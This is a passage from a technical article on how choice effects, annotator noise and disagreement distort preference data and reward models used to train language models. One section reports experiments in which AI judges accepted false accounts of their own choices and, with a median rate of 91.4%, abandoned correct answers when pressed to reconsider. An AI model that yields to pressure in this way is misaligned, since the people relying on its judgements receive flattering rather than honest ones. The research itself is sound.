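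In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, suppose each answer represents a third of the space, and $c$ and its copy split their third. The weighted average win rates then equal the original ones, and $a$ still ranks first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if people's utilities change smoothly with distance in the space and every pair has enough data.

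A case study with simulated annotators tested the method on text. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. It then played three kinds of visitor choosing between pairs of descriptions. The largest group, 40%, liked romance most and food least, and the other two groups had the same preference orders as in the proof. A second dataset, also of 1,000 comparisons, added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which nearly duplicates food.

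The standard fit gave romance the highest average score in the original dataset and art the highest in the one with restaurants. The proof predicts this reversal, because most simulated visitors preferred art to food and most preferred food to romance. The weighted fit produced roughly the same averages from both datasets.

Unlike the theory, the case study used each response in only one comparison, so the result suggests that weighting can help under more realistic conditions. But the experimenters chose the preferences and the extra topic to produce the problem, and again no person made the choices. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how common near-duplicates are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide as clearly by topic.

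Weighting also depends on a judgement about which responses are alike. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. An embedding can only approximate which responses are equivalent to the person choosing. Two answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug may be almost identical as text but completely different to a patient, while a formal and a chatty version of the same advice may lie far apart in the embedding although readers don't care which they get.

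Maura-Rivero and colleagues would drop utilities and compute a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over responses that no other set beats on average in pairwise votes. In their example, the lottery always picks blue, which wins a majority against both red and green. Adding exact copies of a response cannot change the total probability that an answer receives. But according to Halpern and colleagues, approximate copies can affect the lottery no matter how close they are.

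For example, suppose 50.1% of people prefer $x$ to $c$, so the lottery always picks $x$. Then add a paraphrase $x'$ that 49.9% prefer to $c$ and 50.1% prefer to $x$. The three majorities now form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery picks each response with probability one third. Adding a paraphrase that people can barely tell from the original has raised the probability of $c$ from zero to one third.

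Picks from larger slates allow a simpler correction if the analyst knows which responses are interchangeable. In the five-format example, adding up the picks for $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives the shared answer 60 against 40 for $y_3$, and the gap comes out at ln(2/3). To keep a separate term for each response, the analyst can divide its weight in the formula by the number of versions of its answer in the slate, $m_i$:

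$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}/m_i}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}/m_j}$$

With $m = 2$ for the paraphrases and $m = 1$ for $y_3$, the picks of 30, 30 and 40 again give ln(2/3). A nested logit builds a similar grouping into the choice model and estimates how strongly the members of a group compete.

Grouping responses wrongly can also introduce error. Suppose the majority take $y_1$ because they notice it is slightly better written than $y_2$. Then $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ get 60, 0 and 40 picks, and the ordinary formula already gives the correct odds of 1.5 to 1 for $y_1$ against $y_3$. Dividing by the number of versions doubles these odds to 3 to 1.

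Developers can also deal with the problem by removing paraphrases from a slate before anyone chooses, or by asking for full rankings, which take annotators longer. If they use only pairs instead, many comparisons may provide no information about which answer people prefer. When a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, 68% of randomly sampled pairs contain two versions of the same answer.

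## Do people's choices depend on what else is shown and how they are asked?

When near-duplicates split a vote, the logit formula fails because it ignores that people who like one version also like the other. Each person's opinion of every response can still stay fixed. The problem is deeper if those opinions change with the other responses shown or with how people have to answer. Decades of experiments with consumer goods, gambles and simple shapes suggest that this can happen. There is much less evidence about AI responses, and much of it comes from AI judges.

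### Three effects of adding a response

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and people who see responses A and B split evenly between them. The table uses invented numbers to show how the shares might change when people also see a third response, C, under three effects known from research on consumer choice.

| Effect | Response A | Response B | Response C (added) | Shares of A, B and C (%) | Odds of A against B |
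|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Short list of steps | Long answer with explanations | The same short list with a step missing | 56, 42, 2 | 1.33 |
| Compromise | 200 words | 50 words | 600 words | 45, 35, 20 | 1.29 |
| Similarity | Continuous prose | Bulleted list | Another bulleted list, about as good | 46, 29, 25 | 1.59 |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds to stay at 1 in every row, so all three effects violate it. In the table, only the attraction effect also violates regularity, because it raises A's share from 50% to 56%.

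In the attraction effect, C is a decoy that is clearly worse than A, the target, but not clearly worse than B, the competitor. Hardly anyone picks C, but adding it makes people more likely to pick A. No random utility model can reproduce this, even one in which tastes differ between people or noise is correlated between responses.

The compromise effect favours whichever response lies in the middle. In the table, adding the 600-word answer lowers the 50-word answer's share by 15 points and the 200-word answer's by only 5. A random utility model can fit these shares, but only by assuming that 15% of people like the longest answer best, the shortest second and the middle one least. If everyone had an ideal length and liked answers less the further they were from it, nobody would have that order, and the 600-word answer could draw only people who would otherwise choose the 200-word one. A stronger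 compromise effect, such as one that raised the 200-word answer's share above 50%, would break regularity too.

In the similarity effect, most of the people who pick a new response would otherwise have picked the one it resembles, and near-duplicates are the extreme case. Correlated tastes easily explain the effect. For example, if both responses use bulleted lists, people who like such lists now have two to choose from.

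The attraction and similarity effects work in opposite directions. Adding a response that resembles A tends to lower A's odds if the new response is about as good, and may raise them if it is clearly worse. Filling slates by sampling one language model several times produces both kinds of response, so the two effects could partly cancel on average. A small average change in the odds would therefore not show that people ignore the rest of the slate.

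### The original decoy experiment

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) then reported violations of it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Two numbers or ratings described each option. One six-pack of beer, for example, cost 80 cents less than another but scored 20 points lower on quality. A decoy for the cheaper beer might score another 10 points lower and cost no less, or cost more and be no better.

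Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed, giving 558 choices to compare. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time. Excluding those cases, 109 choices differed between the two sessions. In 63% of these, students chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in 37% they chose it only when the decoy was absent, a statistically significant difference. When Huber and colleagues also counted picks of the decoy as losses for the target, the split was 59% to 41%, and the difference was only marginally significant.

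About a fifth of the choices therefore changed between the sessions, and many of the changes went in the opposite direction to the decoy effect. Even though each option was described by only two numbers, ordinary inconsistency was larger than the decoy's average effect. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students had repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect. Comparisons between different groups of students showed larger shifts, with one car getting 44% of the choices without a decoy and 66% with one.

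The evidence for an attraction effect is that shares tended to shift towards the option that the decoy resembled. A violation of regularity alone is weaker evidence, because if nobody picks the decoy, any chance movement between the other two options raises one of their shares and technically breaks regularity.

Huber and colleagues also point out that decoys cause a problem in slates of two, much like the corrected spelling mistake in the earlier example. If everyone prefers the target to the decoy, but people are split when either is paired with the competitor, no single utility scale can fit all three comparisons. The unanimous choice requires an infinite utility gap between target and decoy, but the two split choices imply finite gaps, which add up to a finite one.

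### Why decoys might work, and when they fail

One explanation for the attraction effect is that people compare options two at a time and count wins. The target beats the decoy, while the competitor ties with both, so the target finishes with one win and the others with none. If the competitor also clearly beats the decoy, it gets a win too, and the target's advantage disappears. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) argue in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that many failures to find the effect have this cause.

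On this account, adding a short answer that recommends bleach for a wool carpet would not make readers more likely to choose a good short answer, because the bleach answer is obviously worse than the long answer too. Adding a short answer with a clumsy sentence might, since readers can easily see that it is worse than the good short answer but find it hard to compare with the long one.

Huber and colleagues also suggested that a very poor quality score makes the difference between the other two scores look smaller. They suggested too that people might assume every option on a list has some buyers, and so count the decoy as evidence in favor of its type. A reader who sees three short answers and one long one could similarly infer that short answers are normal for the question.

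Later researchers disagreed about how widely the effect occurs. It often vanished when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality score. Huber and others replied in 2014 that the effect occurs only when people have no strong prior preference between the two main options, notice that the target beats the decoy, and don't especially like or dislike the decoy. In 2021 Trendl and others met these conditions in an experiment with films and, according to Rath and colleagues, found an effect of precisely zero. They concluded that it may be limited to stylised experimental materials.

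Experiments with shapes have also given mixed results. Some found a reversed effect when three rectangles were arranged in a triangle on the screen. Rath and colleagues used the same layout with star shapes designed so that the decoy was clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor, and found a positive effect. They found no overall effect with rectangles. These results support the idea that clear dominance matters, but they concern judgements of simple shapes.

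AI responses are more like films than rows in a product table, because readers form an impression of each response without numbers that show how much worse one is than another. The film result therefore gives some reason to expect weak decoy effects. But several samples from one model can include the same answer with and without an obvious flaw, so one response clearly dominates the other, which seldom happens with two unrelated films.

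### Decoys in search results and medical pages

Research on web search comes closer to choosing among AI responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, analysed logs from three user studies in China, with 25, 50 and 28 participants. They counted a document as having a decoy if a similar but substantially less relevant document appeared within five places of it on the results page. They compared these documents with similar ones that had no decoy.

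With adjustment for the document's rank, the task and the user, the odds of a click were 1.44, 1.24 and 2.41 times as high for documents with decoys in the three datasets. Users also rated these documents 0.14 to 0.36 points more useful, on a scale from 0 (unclicked) to 4. Reading time was significantly longer in only one dataset. In that dataset, the effect on clicks nearly disappeared for the harder tasks.

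These comparisons may exaggerate the effect. A document can have a much less relevant neighbour only if it is reasonably relevant itself. The comparison documents did not have to meet that condition, and the regression did not adjust for relevance. People may therefore have clicked on the documents with decoys because those documents were more relevant. Clicking also differs from picking one winner, because a user can click on several results or none.

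Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, avoided the first problem by randomly assigning people to conditions. Each of the 540 participants looked for answers to one of three questions about COVID-19 treatments. They opened at least three articles on each of four results pages and rated the articles' credibility. In the decoy conditions, an obviously false article (the decoy) appeared near a more plausible false one (the target).

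The decoy had no significant overall effect on any topic. The target's average rating was 3.95 without a decoy and 3.98 with one on the first topic, 3.68 and 3.62 on the second, and 3.96 and 4.01 on the third. The rating was significantly higher with the decoy in only three of the twelve subgroup comparisons. For example, it rose from 3.95 to 4.44 on one topic among people who had opened the decoy first. But among people without prior knowledge of hydroxychloroquine, it fell from 3.97 to 3.40 when a decoy was present. Some subgroups also depended on what people clicked after seeing the page, so random assignment no longer made them comparable.

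The same study gave the task to nine AI models and reported decoy effects more often in them than in people. GPT-4o rated the target higher with a decoy on all three topics. An experiment that used only AI judges would have overstated how common decoy effects were among the human participants.

A direct test would be to show people the same two AI responses alongside different third responses, and compare the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no such experiment with human choosers, though one may exist. The studies of search and medicine make an effect plausible in some settings, but they don't show how large it would be in an ordinary preference dataset, or whether it would violate regularity.

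### Swapping the third response for an AI judge

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran a test of this kind with two Llama 3 models as judges. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several responses each. The judge ranked responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B shown in the same positions both times. They counted a reversal when A ranked above B in one slate and below it in the other.

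| Judge | Reversals, swapped response listed last | Reversals, swapped response listed first | Intransitive trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% | 7.6% |

The last column comes from a separate test with pairs. A trio is intransitive if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

All of these results could occur in choices that follow the multinomial logit exactly. Suppose a judge's probability of ranking A above B is $p$ whatever the third response is. Two independent rankings then disagree with probability

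$$2p(1-p)$$

The reversal rate is 7.1% if $p$ is 0.963 and 17.0% if $p$ is 0.906. A judge that satisfies IIA and ranks its favourite higher about nine times in ten would therefore produce the highest reversal rate in the table. Bradley–Terry choices also form a cycle in 12.7% of trios when the three responses have utilities one unit apart, which is a higher rate than either judge's.

Noise could therefore account for any share of the reversals, from none to all. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often rankings reversed when judges ranked identical slates repeatedly, which would have narrowed the range. If they ran the judges without random sampling, identical slates would give identical rankings, and every reversal would come from the swap. Even then, any small change to the prompt might have reversed the same close judgments. The position of the swapped response clearly mattered,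 though. Reversals were 1.6 times as common for the smaller model, and 1.9 times for the larger one, when the judge read the swapped response first. Noise of the same size in both layouts cannot explain that difference.

Counting reversals can also miss violations of IIA. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) defines choice as context-dependent if one option wins over another in one set and loses to it in a different set. That definition suits someone who always makes the same choice from the same set. When choices are probabilistic, the odds of choosing A over B could fall from 9:1 to 2:1 when the third response changes. This violates IIA, but A is still chosen more often than B, so there is no reversal to count.

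*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, the October 2026 test mentioned earlier, did measure run-to-run noise. An AI decision model called Jev had to choose the right label from a list. Adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed its top choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 15% for a paraphrase of an existing label. Among contested cases, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. This is a similarity effect, and the results rejected the shift that an attraction effect would have produced.

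These percentages don't estimate how often people would change their minds. A language model reads the whole slate as one string of text and doesn't tire or skip the last response. People may overlook a difference that changes a model's output, or notice one that the model ignores. Human annotators differ from each other, while repeated calls to one model all sample the same system. The medical study found different decoy effects in people and models on the same articles, so there is no reliable way to convert one rate into the other.

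### Not noticing that a choice has changed

In experiments on choice blindness, an experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose with the one they rejected, then asks why they chose it. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to AI responses.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by Anthropic. For each pair, participants read a conversation, saw the two responses side by side and picked the better one. On half of the trials, another page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these trials per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or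 any label that could have revealed the swap.

Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The other 91% passed without objection, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 trials as independent when each person supplied four of them. Thirty-nine people reported none of their swaps, so all 18 reports came from the other 11. AI raters sorted the written justifications:

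| What the participant wrote | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had picked | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Gave general praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that the study challenges the assumption that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states, but the evidence is weaker than that. The swap came after the choice, so it could not have affected which response the participant picked. The 34.5% whose reasons fitted their original choice apparently remembered something about it, even though they did not object. Others may have forgotten a text they had read a minute earlier, trusted the website or decided not to bother complaining. Someone can prefer one response for good reasons and later fail to notice that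 it has been replaced.

The 21% who defended the swapped response are better evidence that people can invent reasons for a preference. This matters for annotation projects that treat explanations as a record of why people chose. The result doesn't show that these participants would have chosen differently if asked again, which Wu leaves to future work. Earlier research found that swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, so the procedure may create new preferences as well as reveal weak ones.

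Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs. If two people independently choose the better response with the same probability, this agreement rate implies a probability of about 0.67. The labels therefore reflect some shared preference, but a single label is weak evidence about which response most people would prefer.

Wu also tested whether AI judges would notice a false account of their choices. Fifteen models picked a response and explained why, and the experimenter then congratulated them on picking the other one. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the first answer contained only a letter, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, and the median rate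 of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4%. These models could usually retrieve their earlier choice from the conversation but readily gave it up under pressure.

### What wrong labels do to the fitted utilities

In a third experiment, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then fitted Bradley–Terry reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters to the altered data. For the smaller model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong; for the larger one, this took 32.6%. Accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance with half of the labels swapped.

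The logit explains much of this pattern. If people pick a response with probability $p$ and a fraction $s$ of labels are swapped at random, the recorded probability becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, the response that people prefer still wins more often in the data, but by a smaller margin. With 20% of labels swapped, a true gap of 1.0 becomes 0.57 and a gap of 3.0 becomes 1.22. This shrinkage has little effect on accuracy, but with a fixed penalty the smaller gaps keep the trained language model closer to its starting point.

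Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the picks with the uncorrupted reward model. With half of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores for them rose as it chose from more candidates. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length, even though the labels it was trained on contained no information.

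Errors did more damage when they fell on close pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences reversed. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. Wu argues that the first case is the realistic one, because choice blindness affects weak preferences most, but the evidence for that link comes from the AI judges. The human study also doesn't show how many labels in real datasets are wrong, because its 91% figure is the share of swaps that went unnoticed, and annotation websites don't normally swap people's choices.

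### Changing the question

Annotators may also choose differently because they understand the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned how a vehicle on a grid gained and lost points, then chose between pairs of short paths it could take. A person might reasonably prefer the path that has collected more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions. These criteria can conflict, for instance when one vehicle picks up a coin while the other heads for a distant goal worth far more.

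Both views lead to the same logistic formula but use different quantities as the utility. The experiments therefore tested whether people's choices could move towards a particular definition of utility, not whether choices follow the logit itself.

The strongest intervention displayed the relevant quantity for each path, and it moved choices significantly towards whichever definition the quantity came from. Real annotation projects can't do this because they don't know the utilities in advance. A more practical version trained people to calculate the quantity themselves, and with ten people per condition, it also worked for both definitions. When participants learned the method in one game and then chose in another, only the training based on points collected had a significant effect.

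The simplest intervention changed one sentence, replacing the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with alternatives such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording moved choices significantly towards the intended definition in only one of four cases, the one about immediate outcomes. In another case, it moved them significantly towards a definition it was not designed to favour. Each condition had nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual judgements rather than people, so even the positive results need replication.

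Training people to count points made their choices fit the points-based definition of preference better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the definition itself, which limits what an analyst can infer.

These experiments did not involve judging AI text, but questions about AI text can easily be ambiguous in a similar way. Annotators who answer "Which response is better?" may think of accuracy, tone or what they would like to receive themselves. Other studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, because they want it to learn certain norms. Such choices may poorly predict which response the person would want to read. If a developer pools data collected with different questions, the fitted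 utility averages over those questions, with weights that depend on the number of records from each.

Whether judges compare responses or score them separately can matter as much as how the question is worded. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote responses that an AI judge had rejected to make them more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts. When the judge compared pairs, it switched its preference in about 35% of cases. When it scored each response separately, the order changed in only about 9%. This result, too, is about language models, but it suggests that direct comparison can magnify differences in style. Similar experiments could check whether human annotators react the same way.

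### Position on the screen

People can favour a position even when the options are identical. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

In the multinomial logit, odds of four to one correspond to a utility gap of ln 4, or 1.39. If a website always put a new model's response in the favoured position, an analyst would credit the model with an advantage of that size. Random ordering, which the Airbnb pilot used, removes this systematic advantage. It doesn't remove the effect completely, because the position still adds variation to people's choices. For two responses with a true gap $u$ and a position bonus $g$, random order gives the better response an average probability of

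$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+g)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-g)}}\right]$$

With $u = 1$ and $g = 1.39$, the analyst would estimate a gap of only 0.66. With a milder bonus of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.94. Analysts can correct for this if they record where each response appeared and include position as a feature in the utility. They cannot make this correction if the file lists only the chosen and rejected texts.

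The stockings were identical, so no difference between them could outweigh the effect of position. The advantage from position is probably smaller when responses differ in obvious ways, and it may be larger when they are long and annotators are tired. AI judges also show position bias. Tripathi and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and combined the results, and they excluded OpenAI's GPT models partly because their position bias was strong.

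### Ties and "none of these"

How ties are counted also changes the utilities. In the Airbnb study, counting each tie as half a win for both sides would lower the gap only from 0.59 to 0.55, because ties were rare. If 40% of people preferred one response, 20% preferred the other and 40% preferred neither, excluding ties would give a gap of 0.69, while splitting them would give 0.41.

Excluding ties also tilts a dataset towards the clearer cases, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise left out "can't tell" answers.

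A survey without a tie option forces indifferent people to pick something. If they choose at random, the result resembles splitting the ties evenly. If they choose the longer response or the one on the left, the data will show a preference for length or position that they don't have. Offering a tie option may not solve this, because choosers can be reluctant to use it. Tripathi and colleagues tested four AI judges on responses of matched quality. The judges declared ties in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs, but gave identical scores in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases when they scored the same responses separately.

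Answering "none of these" differs from declaring a tie. A person may have no preference between two excellent responses or between two useless ones, and may prefer one useless response to another without wanting either. If people have no way to reject every response, researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the records.

Leaving out rejections can even reverse the order of the estimated utilities. Suppose 60 people prefer image A and 40 prefer image B, but half of those who prefer A are perfectionists who pick neither and write a new prompt. The records then contain 30 picks of A and 40 of B, so A's estimated utility is 0.29 lower than B's. If everyone had had to choose, it would have been 0.41 higher.

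Recording "none of these" as an option would at least show that 30 people had left. It would also give the utilities a common zero point across prompts, which ordinary choices lack. If the analyst fixes the utility of "none of these" at zero, a response with a utility of 1.0 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as "none of these", whatever the prompt. Utilities are comparable across prompts only if rejection means the same thing everywhere. Someone who can rewrite an image prompt in five seconds will reject more readily than an annotator who gets paid only for completed tasks.

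## What does one fitted utility mean when people disagree?

Even if everyone had steady preferences and judged each response on its own merits, a single utility per response could misrepresent them as a group. Suppose 60% of people value response A over response B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% value B over A by 4. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B has the higher average utility. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, people in the majority pick A with probability 0.881 and people in the minority with probability 0.018. The share of all picks that go to A is

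$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.536$$

Fitting one utility gap to these choices gives ln(0.536/0.464), or 0.14 in favour of A. More data from the same population would make this estimate more precise without changing its sign. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes both responses equally often, training on the fitted gap would make A about four times as common as B. Training on the average utilities would instead make B 55 times as common as A.

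The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Someone who already picks B 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often, even if they come to like it much more. If the minority's gap were 40 instead of 4, B's average lead would be 14.8, but people would still pick A 52.8% of the time.

The size of the error depends on how strong the preferences are relative to the noise. The table keeps the 60/40 split and scales everyone's gap up or down together.

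| Majority's gap for A | Minority's gap for B | Average gap (A minus B) | Share picking A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 49.0% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 48.6% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.4 | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.8 | 58.9% | 0.36 |

When each person's utility gap between two responses is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the fitted gap is close to the average of the individual gaps. When the gaps are large, each person's choice is almost certain, so the fitted gap depends almost entirely on how many people prefer each response.

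*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading but deprives a few of information that could determine whether they can afford college.

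Averaging utilities assumes that a unit of utility represents the same strength of preference for everyone. We cannot confirm this from people's choices, which show how reliably they pick a response but not how much they care. Saying that B is better for the group in the 60/40 example therefore requires a further judgement about how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

Even with that judgement made, one choice per person is not enough to find the response with the higher average. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, propose asking each person to compare the same pair $d$ times. If A wins $W$ times, they estimate that person's gap as

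$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0$$

and average over people. The estimate stays finite even if A wins every time, and its bias shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. In the 60/40 population it would favour A on average with up to 11 repeats, and B with 12 or more. The method needs every answer to be a fresh draw, so it fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it. It also needs far more answers per person than most platforms collect. In January 2024, the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each.

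### Consistent people, inconsistent crowd

Each person in a group can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) while the group violates it. We can add to the example a response C that the majority likes exactly as much as A, and that the minority likes as little as they like A.

| Odds of A against B | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate of A and B | 7.39 | 0.018 | 1.15 |
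| Slate of A, B and C | 7.39 | 0.018 | 0.68 |

Adding C doesn't change either group's odds of picking A over B, but it changes the odds for the whole crowd, because C takes almost half of the majority's picks and very few of the minority's. The minority makes 40% of the picks when only A and B are offered, but 55% of the picks that go to A or B when C is added. Near-duplicates split a vote in the same way, as in the examples of Xu and colleagues, although here A and C could be completely different answers that happen to please the same people.

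Pairwise data would not reveal the problem, because utilities of 0.14 for A and C and 0 for B fit all three pairs exactly. Those utilities predict that B will come last in the slate of three with 30% of the picks, but it comes first with 42%.

In other populations, no single set of utilities can exactly reproduce the pooled pairwise choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition for when one utility per response can do so, which is that the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of responses. This is Luce's product rule in logarithms. A shared liking for concise answers meets the condition because it can be included in each response's utility, but attention that differs from pair to pair generally violates it.

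Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no utilities fit exactly, the estimate converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The utilities therefore again depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

### Letting the utilities vary

Mixed logit treats the crowd as an average of multinomial logits. If $\phi_i$ lists the features of response $i$ and each person has their own weights $\theta$ on those features, then

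$$P(i \mid S) = \int \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\theta \cdot \phi_j}}\, f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $f$ describes how the weights are distributed over the population. The 60/40 population is a mixed logit with two types of people. Economists more often assume a continuous distribution, such as the normal, and estimate its mean and variance. The integral usually has no closed form, so they draw many values of $\theta$, calculate the logit probability for each and average the results. If one person made several choices, they multiply that person's probabilities together for each draw before averaging, so that the same tastes apply to all of them.

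McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. A mixed logit can therefore fit a crowd whose choices violate IIA but, like every random utility model, it can't reproduce an attraction effect.

Flexibility makes the model harder to estimate. A 53.6% share for A could come from the 60/40 population or from people who all favour A by 0.14, and we cannot tell which from one choice per person. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) says that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not identifiable in general. Two types can usually be recovered if there are at least five responses and data on every pair. A second answer from each person helps a lot. If everyone compared A and B twice, 86% would give the same answer both times in the 60/40 population, compared with 50% in the uniform one.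 Halpern and colleagues describe results where two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types, under some assumptions about the structure of responses and tastes.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought mixed logit into direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO multiplies the difference in log-probability ratios between the chosen and rejected responses, $\Delta$, by a fixed number $\beta$. MixDPO replaces $\beta$ with a random sensitivity $b$ and learns its distribution during training:

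$$L = -\ln \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\Delta}}\, f(b)\, db$$

The team tried two distributions for $b$, the lognormal and the gamma, which both allow only positive values. They trained two small open models on three datasets of human choices: PRISM (1,500 annotators and responses from 21 models), the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For each dataset, GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's answers to 425 prompts with the answers of a baseline trained only to imitate. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

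| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the gamma version with Pythia-2.8B on PRISM. The same version lost 11 points with that model on HH-RLHF and 17 points with Llama. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, but its gains were mostly between 2 and 5 points. No person judged any of these answers. DPO kept $\beta$ at 0.1 while MixDPO could learn a different average sensitivity, so some of the difference may come from the average rather than the variation around it.

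Imai and colleagues also measured how much more probability the trained models gave to the responses people had chosen than to the ones they had rejected. On PRISM, the average margin across demographic groups was larger with MixDPO than with DPO. People supplied these labels, so the margin is better evidence about human preferences than the win rates are. But the margin also grows if training enlarges every difference in log-probability, so a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model orders more pairs correctly.

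A more basic limit is that MixDPO allows only positive sensitivities. If $\Delta$ is positive, everyone is more likely than not to prefer the same response, and people differ only in how reliably they pick it. MixDPO could fit the 53.6% share in the 60/40 example only by making everyone mildly favour A, so it cannot represent the 40% who strongly favour B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the model covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is.

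With pairs, the model in effect replaces the logistic curve with a flatter one. Suppose half of the people have a sensitivity of 0.5 and half have 2. When $\Delta$ is 2, the group picks the better response 86% of the time, a logit gap of 1.79. Doubling $\Delta$ raises the gap only to 2.76. A single population with a different noise distribution could produce the same curve. The loss also draws a new sensitivity for every record, so it doesn't link one annotator's choices. The team reads the learned variance, which was lower on HH-RLHF than on the other two datasets, as a measure of how much people differ. It could equally reflect noisier choices or harder prompts.

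### Slates that leave no room for disagreement

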